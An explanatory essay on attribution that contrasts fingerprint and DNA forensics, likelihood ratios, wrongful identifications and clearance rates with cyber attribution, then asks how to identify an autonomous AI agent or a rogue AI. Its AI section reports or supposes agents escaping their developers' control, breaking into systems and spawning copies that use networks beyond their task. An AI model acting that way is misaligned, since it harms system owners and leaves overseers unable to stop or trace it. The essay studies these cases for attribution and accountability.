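# Physical Forensics, Cyber Attribution and the Problem of Identifying a Rogue AI

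## What must investigators establish to attribute an act to someone?

Attribution means establishing who or what was behind an act. In a criminal investigation, it usually means connecting an offence to a person whom a court can try. In computer security, it can also mean finding the machine that an attack came from or the government that ordered it. Both depend on traces, which are anything an act leaves behind that can help show who or what did it, such as a shoemark in a flower bed or a line in a server's log. Software built on AI models can now break into computer systems without a person operating it, so investigators may also have to identify something that is not a person.

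### From noticing an offence to proving it

Suppose a burglar breaks a kitchen window at night and takes a laptop, and an intruder logs in to a company's server with a stolen password and copies its customer records. To punish either of them, the authorities have to notice the offence, collect traces, identify the source of those traces, locate that source, seize it and prove the case.

A householder who has been burgled sees broken glass and a gap on the desk, but a company whose file has been copied may see nothing, because the original is still there. Most computer investigations begin when a system behaves abnormally, according to Herbert Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, so an intrusion that gives no such sign may never be investigated. Even a visible fault may be an accident. In Lin's example, a spreadsheet vanishes from an employee's drive, and network records show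 that the supervisor's computer deleted it. The supervisor may have forgotten deleting it, may be lying, may have been tricked, or may have had her login stolen.

Police control the burgled house while they work, and can photograph the shoemark and swab the glass for blood. On the server, investigators look for login records, any software the intruder left, and the IP address from which the intruder connected. *Untangling Attribution* (Clark and Landau, 2011) compares an IP address to a street address because it identifies a location on the internet but not who is there. The internet provider can often match the address to a subscriber. But Lin notes that the provider may keep those records only briefly or have many customers sharing one address.

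Identifying the source requires a comparison in both physical forensics and cyber attribution. A fingerprint or DNA profile can single out one person, but police can't name that person unless someone has already stored the same pattern with a name. Lin makes the same point about typing rhythm, which may be distinctive enough to single out one person. Without a database, investigators can say at most that the same unknown person carried out two intrusions.

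Once the police have a burglar's name, they look for a person who can be in only one place at a time. A cyber intruder is also a physical person, but may be in a country whose police will not help, and the computers along the route may belong to people who did nothing wrong. A senior FBI official told Landau that in attribution "you're not looking for a computer; you're looking for a person", and that tracing network traffic does not by itself meet the criminal standard of proof. Clark and Landau found that prosecutors prefer evidence from searching premises and following money. To complete an attribution, cyber investigators have therefore relied on evidence from the intruder's physical life, which an AI does not have.

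### The machine, the person and the responsible party

Lin distinguishes three meanings of attribution. An investigator can attribute an intrusion to a machine, to the human who pressed the keys, or to the party ultimately responsible, such as an employer, a gang or a government. Clark and Landau make much the same distinction.

Lin's main example shows how much the answers can differ. An attack on a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco comes from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84. George has taken control of her machine from Greece. He is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group whose head, Sergey, is a close friend of an officer in Russia's security service. Over dinner two weeks earlier, the officer told Sergey he was having trouble with some activity at the San Francisco site, but neither of them talked about hacking.

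Technical work can lead investigators to Karen's computer and, with luck and legal permission, to the one in Greece. It cannot show that George was typing, because someone else might have used George's login. Lin compares this to a car that kills a pedestrian, where knowing who owns the car does not establish who was driving. To identify George, investigators need other kinds of clues, such as a question about the site's security that George posted in a private forum eight days before the attack. Even with a firm case against George, the responsible party could be George alone, the crime group, Russia, China or even Greece. Lin holds that forensic findings cannot settle which, because states have not agreed on rules for assigning responsibility in such cases and the decision becomes partly political.

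Investigators do not always establish these levels in order. In 2013 the security company Mandiant published a report on a hacking group it named APT1. Mandiant identified machines that the group used and linked the group with high confidence to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. It was much less sure of the real names behind the group's online personas. The evidence for the link to the army was circumstantial. The victims worked in industries that China had singled out as strategic, and the unit was in the part of Shanghai from which much of the activity seemed to come. Mandiant acknowledged that another secret, well-funded organisation might have been doing the same work just outside the unit's gates.

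*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar scheme to state cyber operations, treating whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment as independent findings. It regards the technical link between Russia and NotPetya, destructive software that spread around the world in 2017, as settled by a US indictment of six Russian military intelligence officers. No public record shows who authorised the software to spread beyond Ukraine.

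How much of this anyone needs depends on what they plan to do. When thousands of hijacked computers flood a website with traffic, the defender only needs enough of their IP addresses to reduce the traffic to a manageable level. Clark and Landau point out that a mistaken block may keep an innocent user off the site for only a few minutes. Punishing whoever commanded the flood requires a name, and investigators have more time to find it but much less room for error.

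### How strongly a trace points to a source

Forensic scientists express the strength of a trace as a likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if the suspect is the source than if someone else is. Written out, with the vertical bar standing for "given that":

LR = P(evidence | suspect is the source) / P(evidence | someone else is)

A ratio of 1 means the evidence does not help. Anything above 1 supports the suspect being the source, and anything below 1 counts against it. The Forensic Science Regulator's guidance for England and Wales, *Forensic science activities* (2026), makes a calculated ratio the preferred measure wherever there are enough data to support one.

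The ratio does not give the probability that the suspect did it. For that, one has to start from the odds before the evidence came in, the prior odds, and multiply:

odds after the evidence = LR × prior odds

Suppose the burglar left the shoemark, and the suspect is one of 1,001 people who initially seem equally likely to have committed the burglary. The prior odds that the suspect did it are 1 to 1,000. The suspect's shoe would certainly leave such a mark, as would the shoes of one in a hundred of the other people, so the ratio is 1 divided by 0.01, or 100. The odds rise to 100 to 1,000, or 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. Counting people gives the same answer, since about ten of the other thousand wear matching shoes, which makes the suspect one of about eleven. If a second, independent trace has a ratio of 200, the odds become 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%.

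A prosecutor might wrongly tell the jury that because only one person in a hundred has such shoes, the chance that the suspect is innocent is 1%, when on the shoemark alone it is 91%. This mistake is called the prosecutor's fallacy, and the Regulator suggests standard wording for expert reports to guard against it. DNA can make the bottom of the fraction much smaller, but the reasoning is the same. The multiplication must also account for connections between traces, since two clues from the same forged login count as little more than one. *Twelve Guiding Principles and Recommendations for Dealing with Quantitative Evidence* (Balding, Fenton and colleagues, 2017) warns against treating items of evidence as independent when they are not.

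They also warn that a ratio about whether a mark came from a particular shoe may not help a court decide whether the shoe's owner was at the scene, let alone whether the owner is guilty. The Regulator therefore has experts state whether they are addressing the source of a trace, the activity that produced it or the offence itself. Lin's levels guard against much the same mistake, such as blaming Karen for attack traffic that came from her computer when she had done nothing.

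The bottom of the fraction is hard to estimate for digital traces. One of Mandiant's clues was that most of the APT1 sessions it examined used a keyboard set to simplified Chinese. To weigh that clue, investigators must estimate how probable the setting would be if the intruders were not Chinese. Anyone can change a keyboard setting, so the estimate has to include the chance that the intruders planted the clue to implicate someone else, which in cyber operations is called a false flag. That chance limits the ratio. If another culprit would have planted the clue one time in twenty, the bottom of the fraction is at least 0.05 and the ratio cannot exceed 20, however rare the clue would otherwise be. Burglars can also plant evidence, but leaving another person's blood on a window takes more effort than changing a keyboard setting.

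### Who acted, when the actor is an AI

An AI model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, consists of model weights, a file of numbers produced by training. Anyone who has the file can run it on suitable hardware. Each running instance is a copy, and many can run at once from the same weights. An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions, such as running code or using websites.

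The developer trains the model, and the operator is the person or organisation that deploys the agent. Often there is also a provider, a company that runs the model on its own servers for customers and keeps records of their use. The developer may also be the provider. An open-weight model may have no provider, because anyone can download the weights and run them without the developer's knowledge.

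*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a story set in 2030. A householder lets Claude speed up a slow internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult a GPT-based service and a cluster of small open-weight agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the household has been connecting through a defence contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist, and the logs record a version of Claude that nobody acknowledges. In a case like this, "Who did it?" has at least five possible answers, each useful for a different purpose.

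| Answer | What it lets investigators do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Ask the developer to examine, correct or withdraw it | Which of its many copies acted |
| The running copy | Stop that activity | Who started it, and whether other copies will carry on |
| The account | Ask the provider to suspend it and hand over records | Whether the account holder gave the order or a thief did |
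| The operator | Question, sue or arrest someone | Whether the operator intended the act, or knew of it |
| The developer | Find out how the model came to behave that way | Whether the fault lay in training or in the operator's instructions |

No single party holds the evidence for all five. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) observes that the victim sees the agent's actions and the traffic, while the provider sees requests to its model and the accounts that sent them. Neither alone can link the actions to an account. When an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026, the connection emerged only once the two companies' separate inquiries came together. Chocron and colleagues define attributing an agent as finding its operator. Their method depends on a provider's records, so it does not cover operators who run a model on their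 own hardware.

Arbel and colleagues think that finding the operator, which they call "thin" identity, is necessary but not enough. They also want "thick" identity, which means identifying the AI itself as a unit with stable goals, so that the law can aim penalties at it. They compare the problem to identical twins. If the twins care nothing for each other, punishing one for the other's crime deters nobody, and if they share every aim, a court has to treat them as one. Other legal scholars, including Jack Balkin, hold that the law need only divide rights and duties among human beings. The case for penalising an AI depends on its goals being stable enough for a penalty to affect, which is a large assumption about software that may run for only ten minutes. Police trying to halt an intrusion need only know whether other copies will continue it after they stop one.

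Responsibility becomes more diffuse when agents trigger one another's actions. The case studies in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describe people treating an agent's owner as responsible, although the agent did not reliably act as though it answered to that owner. Ordinary judgments of blame also shift. In experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), adding a developer to the story lowered participants' ratings of the human user but left their ratings of the AI largely unchanged. These ratings don't establish who did what, but jurors may bring the same intuitions to court.

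### Misuse and autonomous action

When a person directs an AI agent to rob a company, investigators must show that the person intended the result. The agent may make the operator harder to find, and investigators should expect the operator to hide. But the operator is still a human with a motive and probably a bank account, who can be arrested and prosecuted in the usual way, and fear of that may deter others.

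A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues ends no responsible human has authorised, outside the control of its developer and operator. An agent that misreads its instructions and does damage is not rogue if its operator can still switch it off. The operator of a rogue AI may be innocent and eager to help, and even a confession of carelessness would not stop copies running elsewhere. SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, requires developers to assess catastrophic risks, including a model evading its developer's or user's control. Arbel and colleagues point out that the law does not specify how to attribute the evasion when one model runs as millions of copies.

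Schnader (2019), in *Mal-Who?*, considered an AI that exists only on networks and has no human directing it, though Schnader judged the technology of the time far from able to produce one. Schnader asked whether a court should treat such an AI as located where most of its servers are or where the data it uses are, a question that hardly arises for a burglar. Investigators could find every machine involved in a rogue AI's acts and still have no person at the keyboard to name. The party ultimately responsible might then be a company that was careless months earlier, and after taking that company to court, someone would still have to find and stop the remaining copies.

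## How do fingerprints and DNA identify a person, and how often do they fail?

Forensic science starts from the exchange principle of the French scientist Edmond Locard (1877–1966), which holds that an offender brings something to the scene of a crime and takes something away. It is usually shortened to "every contact leaves a trace". For example, a burglar leaves skin cells on the window frame and carries off specks of glass in a sleeve. Investigators may not find these traces or be able to tell whose they are, and innocent visitors leave traces too. Fingerprints and DNA matter so much because they can lead police to one named person.

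### From a smudge to a name

Fingertips have raised ridges, and a touch leaves part of their pattern behind in sweat and oil. This mark, called a latent print, is often smudged or incomplete, and may be invisible until a technician brushes it with powder or exposes it to superglue vapour. The prints in police files are much clearer because a known person rolled each finger on a card or scanner.

*A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), by the US Justice Department's Inspector General, describes how the FBI Laboratory examines latent prints. An examiner first decides whether the print has enough reliable detail to identify anyone. Many people share the same loops and whorls, so the examiner relies mainly on minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits in two. If police have no suspect, the examiner marks the minutiae on a digital image, and software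 scores them against the stored prints and returns the 10 or 20 closest candidates. In 2011 the FBI's criminal file covered more than 67 million people.

The software only returns the nearest candidates, even when the right person is not on file, and an examiner has to compare each one with the latent print side by side. The examiner then reports an identification, an exclusion or an inconclusive result, and a second examiner verifies any identification. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, or PCAST, found in its 2016 report *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* that examiners did not share a rule for how much similarity was enough. Some wanted eight or twelve matching features, and others used no fixed number.

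### Brandon Mayfield

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people and injured more than 1,400. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a plastic bag of detonators and sent an image of it to the FBI through Interpol. The FBI's search returned 20 candidates, including Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. On 19 March an examiner concluded that Mayfield had left the print, and a second examiner and a unit chief agreed. The Inspector General later reconstructed the case in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006).

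The FBI put Mayfield under 24-hour surveillance. Agents learned that he was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute, but they found nothing that linked him to the bombings. On 13 April the Spanish laboratory reported that its own comparison was negative. Two days later, without finding out why the Spanish disagreed, the FBI's examiners said they were "absolutely confident". Then reporters began asking about an American suspect, and on 6 May the FBI arrested Mayfield as a material witness, a status that lets a court detain someone whose testimony it may need. On 19 May a court-appointed independent expert also attributed the print to Mayfield, but the same day Spanish police named an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud, as its source. Mayfield went home the next day, after two weeks in custody, and the FBI later apologised.

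Mayfield's print was unusually similar to Daoud's. Ten of the minutiae that the FBI used to identify Mayfield also served to identify Daoud. Daoud was not in the FBI's database, so the software searched millions of other people's prints and found one very close to his. The Office of the Inspector General attributed the error only partly to this coincidence. After finding the ten similarities, the examiners began to reason backwards from Mayfield's clear print and to "find" matching features in the murky latent print. FBI scientists later reported that the first examiner had reinterpreted five of the seven points originally marked, to fit Mayfield's print better. The whole upper left part of the latent print did not match. The examiners explained this away as a separate touch, perhaps by another finger, although the ridges flowed consistently across the gap.

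Requiring a minimum number of matching points would not necessarily have prevented the error, because the examiners believed they had at least 15 and many advocates of a fixed threshold want 12. Mayfield's religion did not cause the original error either, since the examiners did not know of it then, but they knew by the time the Spanish disagreed. His faith and his clients were almost no evidence about who had touched the bag, but they made a bad match easier to believe. One examiner admitted that the laboratory might have looked again more sceptically if the match had been to someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless figure from American advertisements.

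The FBI now requires examiners to record what they see in a latent print before they look at any candidate match. In the cases it considers riskiest, the second examiner works without knowing what the first one concluded.

### Testing the examiners

For about a century, courts accepted fingerprint evidence without a large-scale measurement of how often examiners were wrong. After the Mayfield case, an FBI review committee asked for one, and Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues reported the results in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011). They ran a black-box study, in which researchers who know the true source of each print count examiners' wrong answers without asking how the examiners reached them. Each of 169 examiners compared about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. In 520 of the pairs, both prints came from the same finger. The other 224 each combined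 a latent print with one from the FBI's database that looked similar but came from a different finger, which made the test hard.

The examiners made six false identifications in 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, or about 0.1%. They wrongly excluded a match in 7.5% of comparisons of prints from the same finger, and 85% of the examiners did so at least once. No two examiners made the same false identification, so an independent second opinion should have caught all six. When Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues gave examiners some of the same pairs again (*Repeatability and Reproducibility*, 2012), the examiners repeated none of four false identifications but 30% of the false exclusions.

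The newest successor, *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025), by Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, tested 156 examiners on lookalike prints from the FBI's current search system, which is larger than the old one and finds closer lookalikes. Each examiner received 20 pairs of prints from the same finger and 80 from different fingers, without knowing the proportion, according to To and Cuellar's *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* (2026). The examiners answered as follows:

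| Examiner's answer | Prints from the same finger | Prints from different fingers |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 62.6% | 0.2% |
| Exclusion | 4.2% | 69.8% |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Latent print not usable | 15.8% | 17.2% |

By these figures, examiners were about 300 times more likely to make an identification when the prints came from the same finger than when they did not (62.6 divided by 0.2). This is a rough likelihood ratio, and the chance that an identification is right also depends on the prior odds. Before verification, about 97% of identifications will be right if one in ten of the candidates an examiner looks at is the true source, but only about 76% if one in a hundred is. If the true source is not on file, as in Daoud's case, every identification from the search is wrong.

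One examiner made most of the false identifications in the 2025 study, so the average understates that person's error rate and overstates the rate among the others. Unlike in casework, the examiners in these studies knew they were being tested, which may have made them more careful, and they worked without the second examiner who would normally check an identification. To and Cuellar add that some participants did not finish. The 156 participants were given 100 pairs each, which should have produced 15,600 answers, but the researchers received 14,224.

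Fingerprint identification can also fail because a database search doesn't return the right print for the examiner to compare. CSAFE (2025), a forensic science research centre based at Iowa State University, describes a test in which examiners ran prints through a database search. They made no false identifications, but they reported no match for 41% of the test prints even though the source was in the database. In all but two of these misses, the software had not returned the right candidate. A fingerprint search therefore has a fair chance of missing a guilty person whose prints are on file, and a small risk of falsely matching an innocent one.

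### The 2009 and 2016 reviews, and the replies

In 2009 the US National Research Council reviewed the whole of forensic science. According to Live Science's *Forensic Science System Needs Overhaul*, the council concluded that nuclear DNA analysis, which uses DNA from the cell nucleus, was the only method rigorously shown to connect evidence with a specific person consistently and with high certainty. The council accepted that some evidence supports the belief that fingerprint ridge patterns are unique and last a lifetime. But even if every finger is unique, an examiner may not be able to distinguish smudged prints from different fingers.

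Seven years later, PCAST concluded that only black-box studies can establish the accuracy of a method that depends on human judgment. It found two suitable studies of fingerprint comparison and accepted the method as valid, but with a false-positive rate that many jurors would find surprisingly high. Among definite answers, the best estimate was 1 false positive in 604 from the FBI's study and 1 in 24 from another crime laboratory's. PCAST wanted juries to hear the upper ends of the statistical ranges, 1 in 306 and 1 in 18. It also accepted DNA analysis of samples from one person, but found no suitable studies to support matching a shoemark to a particular shoe by its nicks and scratches.

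Practitioners and prosecutors objected to the report. The FBI called it "erroneous" and "overbroad", according to The Intercept's *FBI and DOJ Vow to Continue Using Junk Science* (2016), and the Justice Department indicated that it would not follow the recommendations. The National District Attorneys Association (2016), the largest organisation of American prosecutors, disputed the report's logic in a letter to President Obama. Forensic organisations argued that experience, training and accreditation could also establish that a method works, and one group compared examiners to doctors, who often treat patients without firm evidence from studies. PCAST (2017) replied in an addendum that patients consent to treatment and that experts in court must meet a legal standard of reliability.

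The Justice Department had also said that PCAST overlooked numerous published studies. PCAST asked for them and reviewed more than 400 papers that its critics cited, most of which it had already read. In late December 2016, the department told PCAST that it had no further studies to offer.

Two other criticisms were better. The fingerprint specialists on a federal standards body worried that endless black-box testing would take money from research into automated comparison, and PCAST largely agreed with them about fingerprints. *PCAST Recommends More Forensic Science* (2016) pointed out that a statistical range that allows for a higher error rate equally allows for a lower one, so quoting only the upper end makes examiners look worse than the evidence supports. Even so, the 2025 results were closer to PCAST's upper figure than to its best estimate. Again counting only definite answers, the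 examiners were wrong on roughly 1 in 350 pairs from different fingers.

### How a DNA profile works

DNA analysis escaped most of this criticism because it leaves less to an examiner's judgment. A forensic laboratory examines a set of places on the chromosomes, called loci, rather than the whole genome. At each locus, a sequence of two to six DNA letters repeats. The number of repeats varies from person to person, and each variant is called an allele. Everyone has two alleles at each locus, one from each parent, though they may be the same.

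Suppose police swab blood from the broken kitchen window. The laboratory extracts the DNA, makes many copies of the chosen stretches with a chemical process called PCR, and measures the length of the copies, which gives the number of repeats. According to PCAST, the measurements are so precise that an error would have to be ten times the usual size to get a length wrong by a single letter. The result is a DNA profile, a list of numbers such as 12 and 15 repeats at the first locus and 8 and 8 at the second.

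A computer can compare this list with a suspect's profile or with a database. The FBI's national index holds profiles from convicted offenders, unsolved crimes and, in more than half of the states, people police have arrested. Two full profiles match only if all their alleles are the same.

To work out how rare a profile is, analysts multiply. Take a made-up example in which the burglar has two different alleles at the first locus, one with a frequency of 0.1 in the population and the other with a frequency of 0.2. A person can inherit the first from the mother and the second from the father, or the other way round, so the frequency of this pair is:

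2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.04

In this example, one person in 25 has the same pair of alleles at the first locus. When both alleles in a pair are the same, the analyst squares that allele's frequency to get the frequency of the pair. If the loci are independent, the analyst can multiply the frequencies at each locus to get the frequency of the whole profile, which is called the product rule. Ten loci with a frequency of 1 in 25 each give a profile frequency of 0.04¹⁰, or about 1 in 100 trillion, in a world of about eight billion people.

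PCAST put the usual probability that an unrelated person would match a DNA profile by chance at less than 1 in 10 billion. That figure depends on how common each allele is, which the FBI originally estimated from about 200 unrelated people in each of six population groups. It also depends on the alleles being independent of each other, which is not quite true among people with shared ancestry and far from true within families. With the 13 loci that American laboratories used for many years, the chance of a match between a parent and child or between siblings may be around 1 in 100,000.

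### Why the real strength is lower

The product rule gives the probability that another person has the same profile by coincidence. But someone may also match because a laboratory worker switched two tubes or a stray cell got into the sample. PCAST judged that human error of this kind is much more likely than a coincidental match.

Suppose, again with an invented figure, that the laboratory would report a false match to an innocent suspect once in 10,000 cases. The likelihood ratio has to include both ways of going wrong:

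LR = 1 / (10⁻¹⁴ + 10⁻⁴) ≈ 10,000

The coincidence term is now too small to matter. Testing ten more loci would make a chance match a trillion times less likely, but the ratio would still be about 10,000. If the suspect was initially one of about a million people who could have been the source, a ratio of 10¹⁴ would make it almost certain that the suspect was the source, but a ratio of 10,000 leaves a probability of about 1%, and police would need other evidence. The same limit applies if the laboratory makes no mistake but there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the suspect's DNA reached the scene innocently. The ratio for whether the suspect committed the crime then can't be much above 10,000.

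DNA identification can fail when samples are contaminated. German police spent years searching for a woman whose DNA had been found at about 40 crime scenes in three countries, including the scenes of six murders. The DNA came from a worker at the factory that made the cotton swabs investigators used to collect samples.

Mixtures are a more common difficulty. When several people have touched an object, their alleles appear together, and the analyst may not know how many people contributed or which alleles came from the same person. In a Virginia double-murder case, the prosecutor told the jury that the chance of a coincidental match to DNA on a glove was 1 in 1.1 billion. A later paper argued that it was closer to 1 in 2. What analysts know about a case can also influence how they interpret a mixture. In a study by Itiel Dror and Greg Hampikian that PCAST describes, 17 DNA experts examined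 a mixture from a real rape case without knowing that another suspect had implicated the defendant. The original analysts had known this, and only one of the 17 experts agreed with them, while 12 excluded the defendant. Software now does much of the interpretation, but in 2016 PCAST considered it proven only for mixtures of up to three people in which the smallest contributor supplied at least a fifth of the DNA.

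### Lukis Anderson

The sample that put Lukis Anderson in jail involved none of these mistakes. On the night of 29 November 2012, a group of men broke into the house of Raveesh Kumra, an investor in Monte Sereno, California, tied him up and gagged him with duct tape, and he suffocated. Analysts found unfamiliar DNA on several items. The state's database matched DNA from the tape to DeAngelo Austin, from a pair of latex gloves to Javier Garcia, and from Kumra's fingernails to Anderson. Anderson was a 26-year-old homeless man who lived ten miles away in San Jose. He was in the database because he had once tried to climb through the window of a house while drunk.

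Police charged Anderson with murder, for which he could have faced the death penalty. According to The Marshall Project's *Framed for Murder By His Own DNA* (2018), Anderson drank so heavily that he thought he might have done it and forgotten. Detectives looking for a connection found that he had been in the same jail as a friend of Austin's, and that the friend's ankle monitor put the friend near Anderson's usual streets two days before the murder. One officer told Anderson that he had never seen a DNA match turn out wrong.

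Anderson had been in jail for more than a month when his public defender, Kelley Kulick, obtained his medical records. An ambulance had taken him to hospital, almost unconscious from drink, and staff had admitted him at 10:45 p.m. The intruders entered Kumra's house at 11:30 or later that night. Kulick told Discover Magazine, for its article *How Indirect DNA Transfer Is Challenging Forensics and Overturning Wrongful Convictions*, that hospital staff had checked on him every 15 minutes all night. The lead detective, Erin Lunsford, retraced Anderson's day and came to accept that he was innocent.

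Lunsford also worked out how Anderson's DNA had reached Kumra. The two paramedics who picked Anderson up from a pavement in San Jose went to Kumra's house three hours later. They may have clipped the same pulse monitor onto both men's fingers or carried Anderson's cells on their uniforms, but nobody knows which. Anderson had spent almost half a year in jail.

The database matches were correct for all three men. The DNA on the fingernails was Anderson's, and the DNA on the tape was Austin's. But a match could not establish how the DNA got there, and the police had assumed an answer. Forensic scientists treat "whose DNA is this?" as a question about the source and "how did it get here?" as a question about activity.

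They settled the activity question for Austin and Garcia with other evidence. Phone records placed both men near Monte Sereno that night, and Austin's sister, who had known Kumra for years, admitted giving her brother a map of the house. Garcia's lawyer argued that his DNA had also arrived innocently, on gloves that a cousin had borrowed along with Garcia's phone. The jury did not believe this and convicted him. There were no phone records for Anderson, and the link through the jail was the sort of coincidence detectives can find for many people if they look hard enough.

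Experiments suggest that DNA moves easily between people. Roland van Oorschot, the Australian scientist who first showed that a touch could leave a usable profile, had volunteers sit around a table and share a jug of juice for 20 minutes. They never touched each other, but a third of them ended up with another volunteer's DNA on their hands. About half of the chairs and glasses also carried DNA from people who had not been in the room. Roughly one person in five has someone else's DNA on their fingernails, so a match from there is weaker evidence than it sounds. More sensitive tests make the problem worse, because a test that can build a profile from a handful of cells will also detect cells that arrived by accident.

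Few laboratories study transfer, so nobody knows how often it leads police to the wrong person. The district attorney's office regarded Anderson's case as a freak event. Peter Gill, a British forensic researcher, guesses that a dozen miscarriages of justice go undetected for each one that comes to light, but he has no data to support this. European forensic institutes have encouraged their scientists to testify about how DNA got onto an object as well as whose it is. Many American analysts resist this because they lack the data, and some defence lawyers fear that analysts who work for the police would guess in the prosecution's favour. It is safer to follow van Oorschot's advice and never rely on DNA evidence alone.

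### Reaching people who are in no police database

A database search fails if the person who left the DNA has never given police a sample. Investigators can then use investigative genetic genealogy, which looks for the person's relatives. The laboratory makes a different kind of profile, covering hundreds of thousands of single-letter differences across the genome, and investigators upload it to a genealogy service that permits police searches. The service looks for long stretches of DNA that the unknown person shares with its users. On average, first cousins share 12.5% of their DNA, second cousins about 3% and third cousins less than 1%, so investigators can estimate how closely two people are related from how much DNA they share.

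Genealogists then use sources such as birth records and obituaries to trace the users' family trees back to a common ancestor and forward through all the descendants. They narrow down the descendants by sex, age and where each person lived at the time of the crime. Since people can have hundreds of third cousins, one customer who uploads a profile may make many relatives traceable, most of whom never agreed to it.

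In 2018 this method led California police to Joseph DeAngelo, a former police officer who had committed murders and rapes across the state in the 1970s and 1980s. Police followed him, collected DNA that he had left on his car door and a discarded tissue, and compared it with DNA from the crimes. He pleaded guilty in 2020 to 13 murders. The direct DNA comparison is essential because the family tree gives police only a lead. Genealogy also doesn't answer the activity question. It could have led police to Anderson even if he had never been arrested.

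### Why these traces are so useful

People leave fingerprints and DNA without meaning to, and even those who take precautions often fail. Kumra's killers wore gloves and apparently tried to wash the DNA off in the kitchen sink, but the laboratory still found Garcia's profile on the gloves. Precautions do help, though. The Marshall Project describes a Canadian study of 350 sexual homicides in which about a third of the killers seemed to have tried to avoid leaving DNA. Police solved half of those cases and 83% of the others.

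Both traces are also hard to change, whereas an intruder can abandon a stolen password after using it. Fingerprint ridges form before birth and keep the same pattern for life unless scars or disease alter them. A person's DNA profile is the same in almost every cell and also lasts for life, although a bone marrow transplant can replace the profile in the blood with the donor's. This permanence let police compare DeAngelo's DNA with samples that were decades old. Because people carry these patterns in their bodies, police can also check for a mistake by taking a fresh sample from a suspect in custody.

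Identical twins are the exception, because they start from the same fertilised egg and their standard DNA profiles match at every locus. Testing more of the usual loci will not separate them. Their fingerprints do differ, because the ridges depend partly on conditions in the womb, so police can still tell the twins apart if the culprit also left a clear print at the scene.

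## How much crime do physical traces solve, and what does bodily presence add?

Fingerprints and DNA can lead police to a stranger, but most solved crimes do not seem to depend on them. Often someone saw the offender, already knew them or caught them in the act. Laboratory evidence helps most with crimes such as burglary, where usually nobody saw or knew the offender, but police still do not solve most of those crimes.

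### How many crimes police solve

American police count a crime as cleared when they arrest somebody for it, or when they identify the offender but cannot make an arrest, for example because the offender has died. In 2025 they cleared 47.4% of reported violent crimes and 17.4% of reported property crimes, according to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026). *Murders in 2025 Were Likely Solved at the Highest Rate This Century*, by the crime analyst Jeff Asher (2026), estimates that police cleared about 66.5% of murders that year, up from about 50% in 2021 and 2022. Asher thinks the rate rose mainly because murders fell while the number solved stayed roughly level, and because fewer killers used guns, which make murders harder to solve. He thinks better policing may also have helped, but regards that as unproven.

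National rates for other offences are lower. *Baltimore Police's 2025 Clearance Rates Beat National Averages* (2026) puts the national rate for robbery at 27.6%, though that figure predates the final 2025 data. When those data came out, Asher (2026) noted that the rates for murder, robbery and burglary were the highest in decades.

England and Wales use a stricter measure, the share of recorded crimes for which police have charged a suspect or summonsed one to court. These are some of the figures for the year to March 2026 in the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026):

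| Offence | Suspect charged or summonsed | Closed with no suspect identified |
|---|---|---|
| Shoplifting | 23.2% | 52.7% |
| Robbery | 10.5% | 50.3% |
| Residential burglary | 5.0% | 72.4% |
| Sexual offences | 4.7% | 14.5% |
| Vehicle theft and interference | 2.8% | 83.2% |
| All offences with a victim | 7.3% | 40.9% |

The bottom row excludes fraud and computer misuse, which a national bureau records separately from local police forces. Homicide has by far the highest charge rate, at 61.5%, and that figure will rise as slow investigations finish. For homicides recorded in the year to March 2023, the charge rate was 58.2% when the Home Office first published it and is now 77.6%.

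Police usually have a suspect in sexual offences but rarely bring a charge. They closed almost half of these cases because of difficulties with the evidence or because the victim did not support further action, and another quarter were still open at the end of the year. DNA may help little here, because it can establish that two people had contact but not whether both consented.

These rates depend heavily on how police count. In 2024, New York's police cleared 46% of murders counting only those reported and solved in the same quarter, but 82% counting every murder solved in the quarter, whenever it happened. The New York City Council, which published both figures, also points out that most violent and property crimes in the United States are never reported to the police. The share of all crime that police solve must therefore be well below the official rates.

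### How often forensic evidence plays a part

*Role and Impact of Forensic Evidence in the Criminal Justice Process* (Peterson, Sommers and colleagues, 2010) tracked evidence through the criminal justice system in five American jurisdictions. Laboratories examined physical evidence in 81% of homicides, but in fewer than 20% of rapes and fewer than 10% of assaults, burglaries and robberies. Police never sent most of the unexamined evidence to a laboratory. They submitted evidence in fewer than 15% of assaults, burglaries and robberies, and laboratories examined most of what they received.

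If American police clear about a quarter of robberies and laboratories examine evidence in fewer than a tenth, then most cleared robberies involve no laboratory evidence. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different years and places, but the gap is wide. *Influence of Forensic Science on the Outcomes of Homicide Cases* (2010) cites a similar pattern in a 1963 survey, where scientific evidence was present in almost 90% of cases but investigators used it in 1%.

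Even in murder cases, where laboratories nearly always have something to examine, the evidence may not identify anyone. Big Think's *The C.S.I. Effect* describes a review of 400 murder cases in five jurisdictions. Only 13.5% of the cases had physical evidence linking the suspect to the scene or the victim. Forensic evidence had very little effect on whether police made an arrest or a court convicted.

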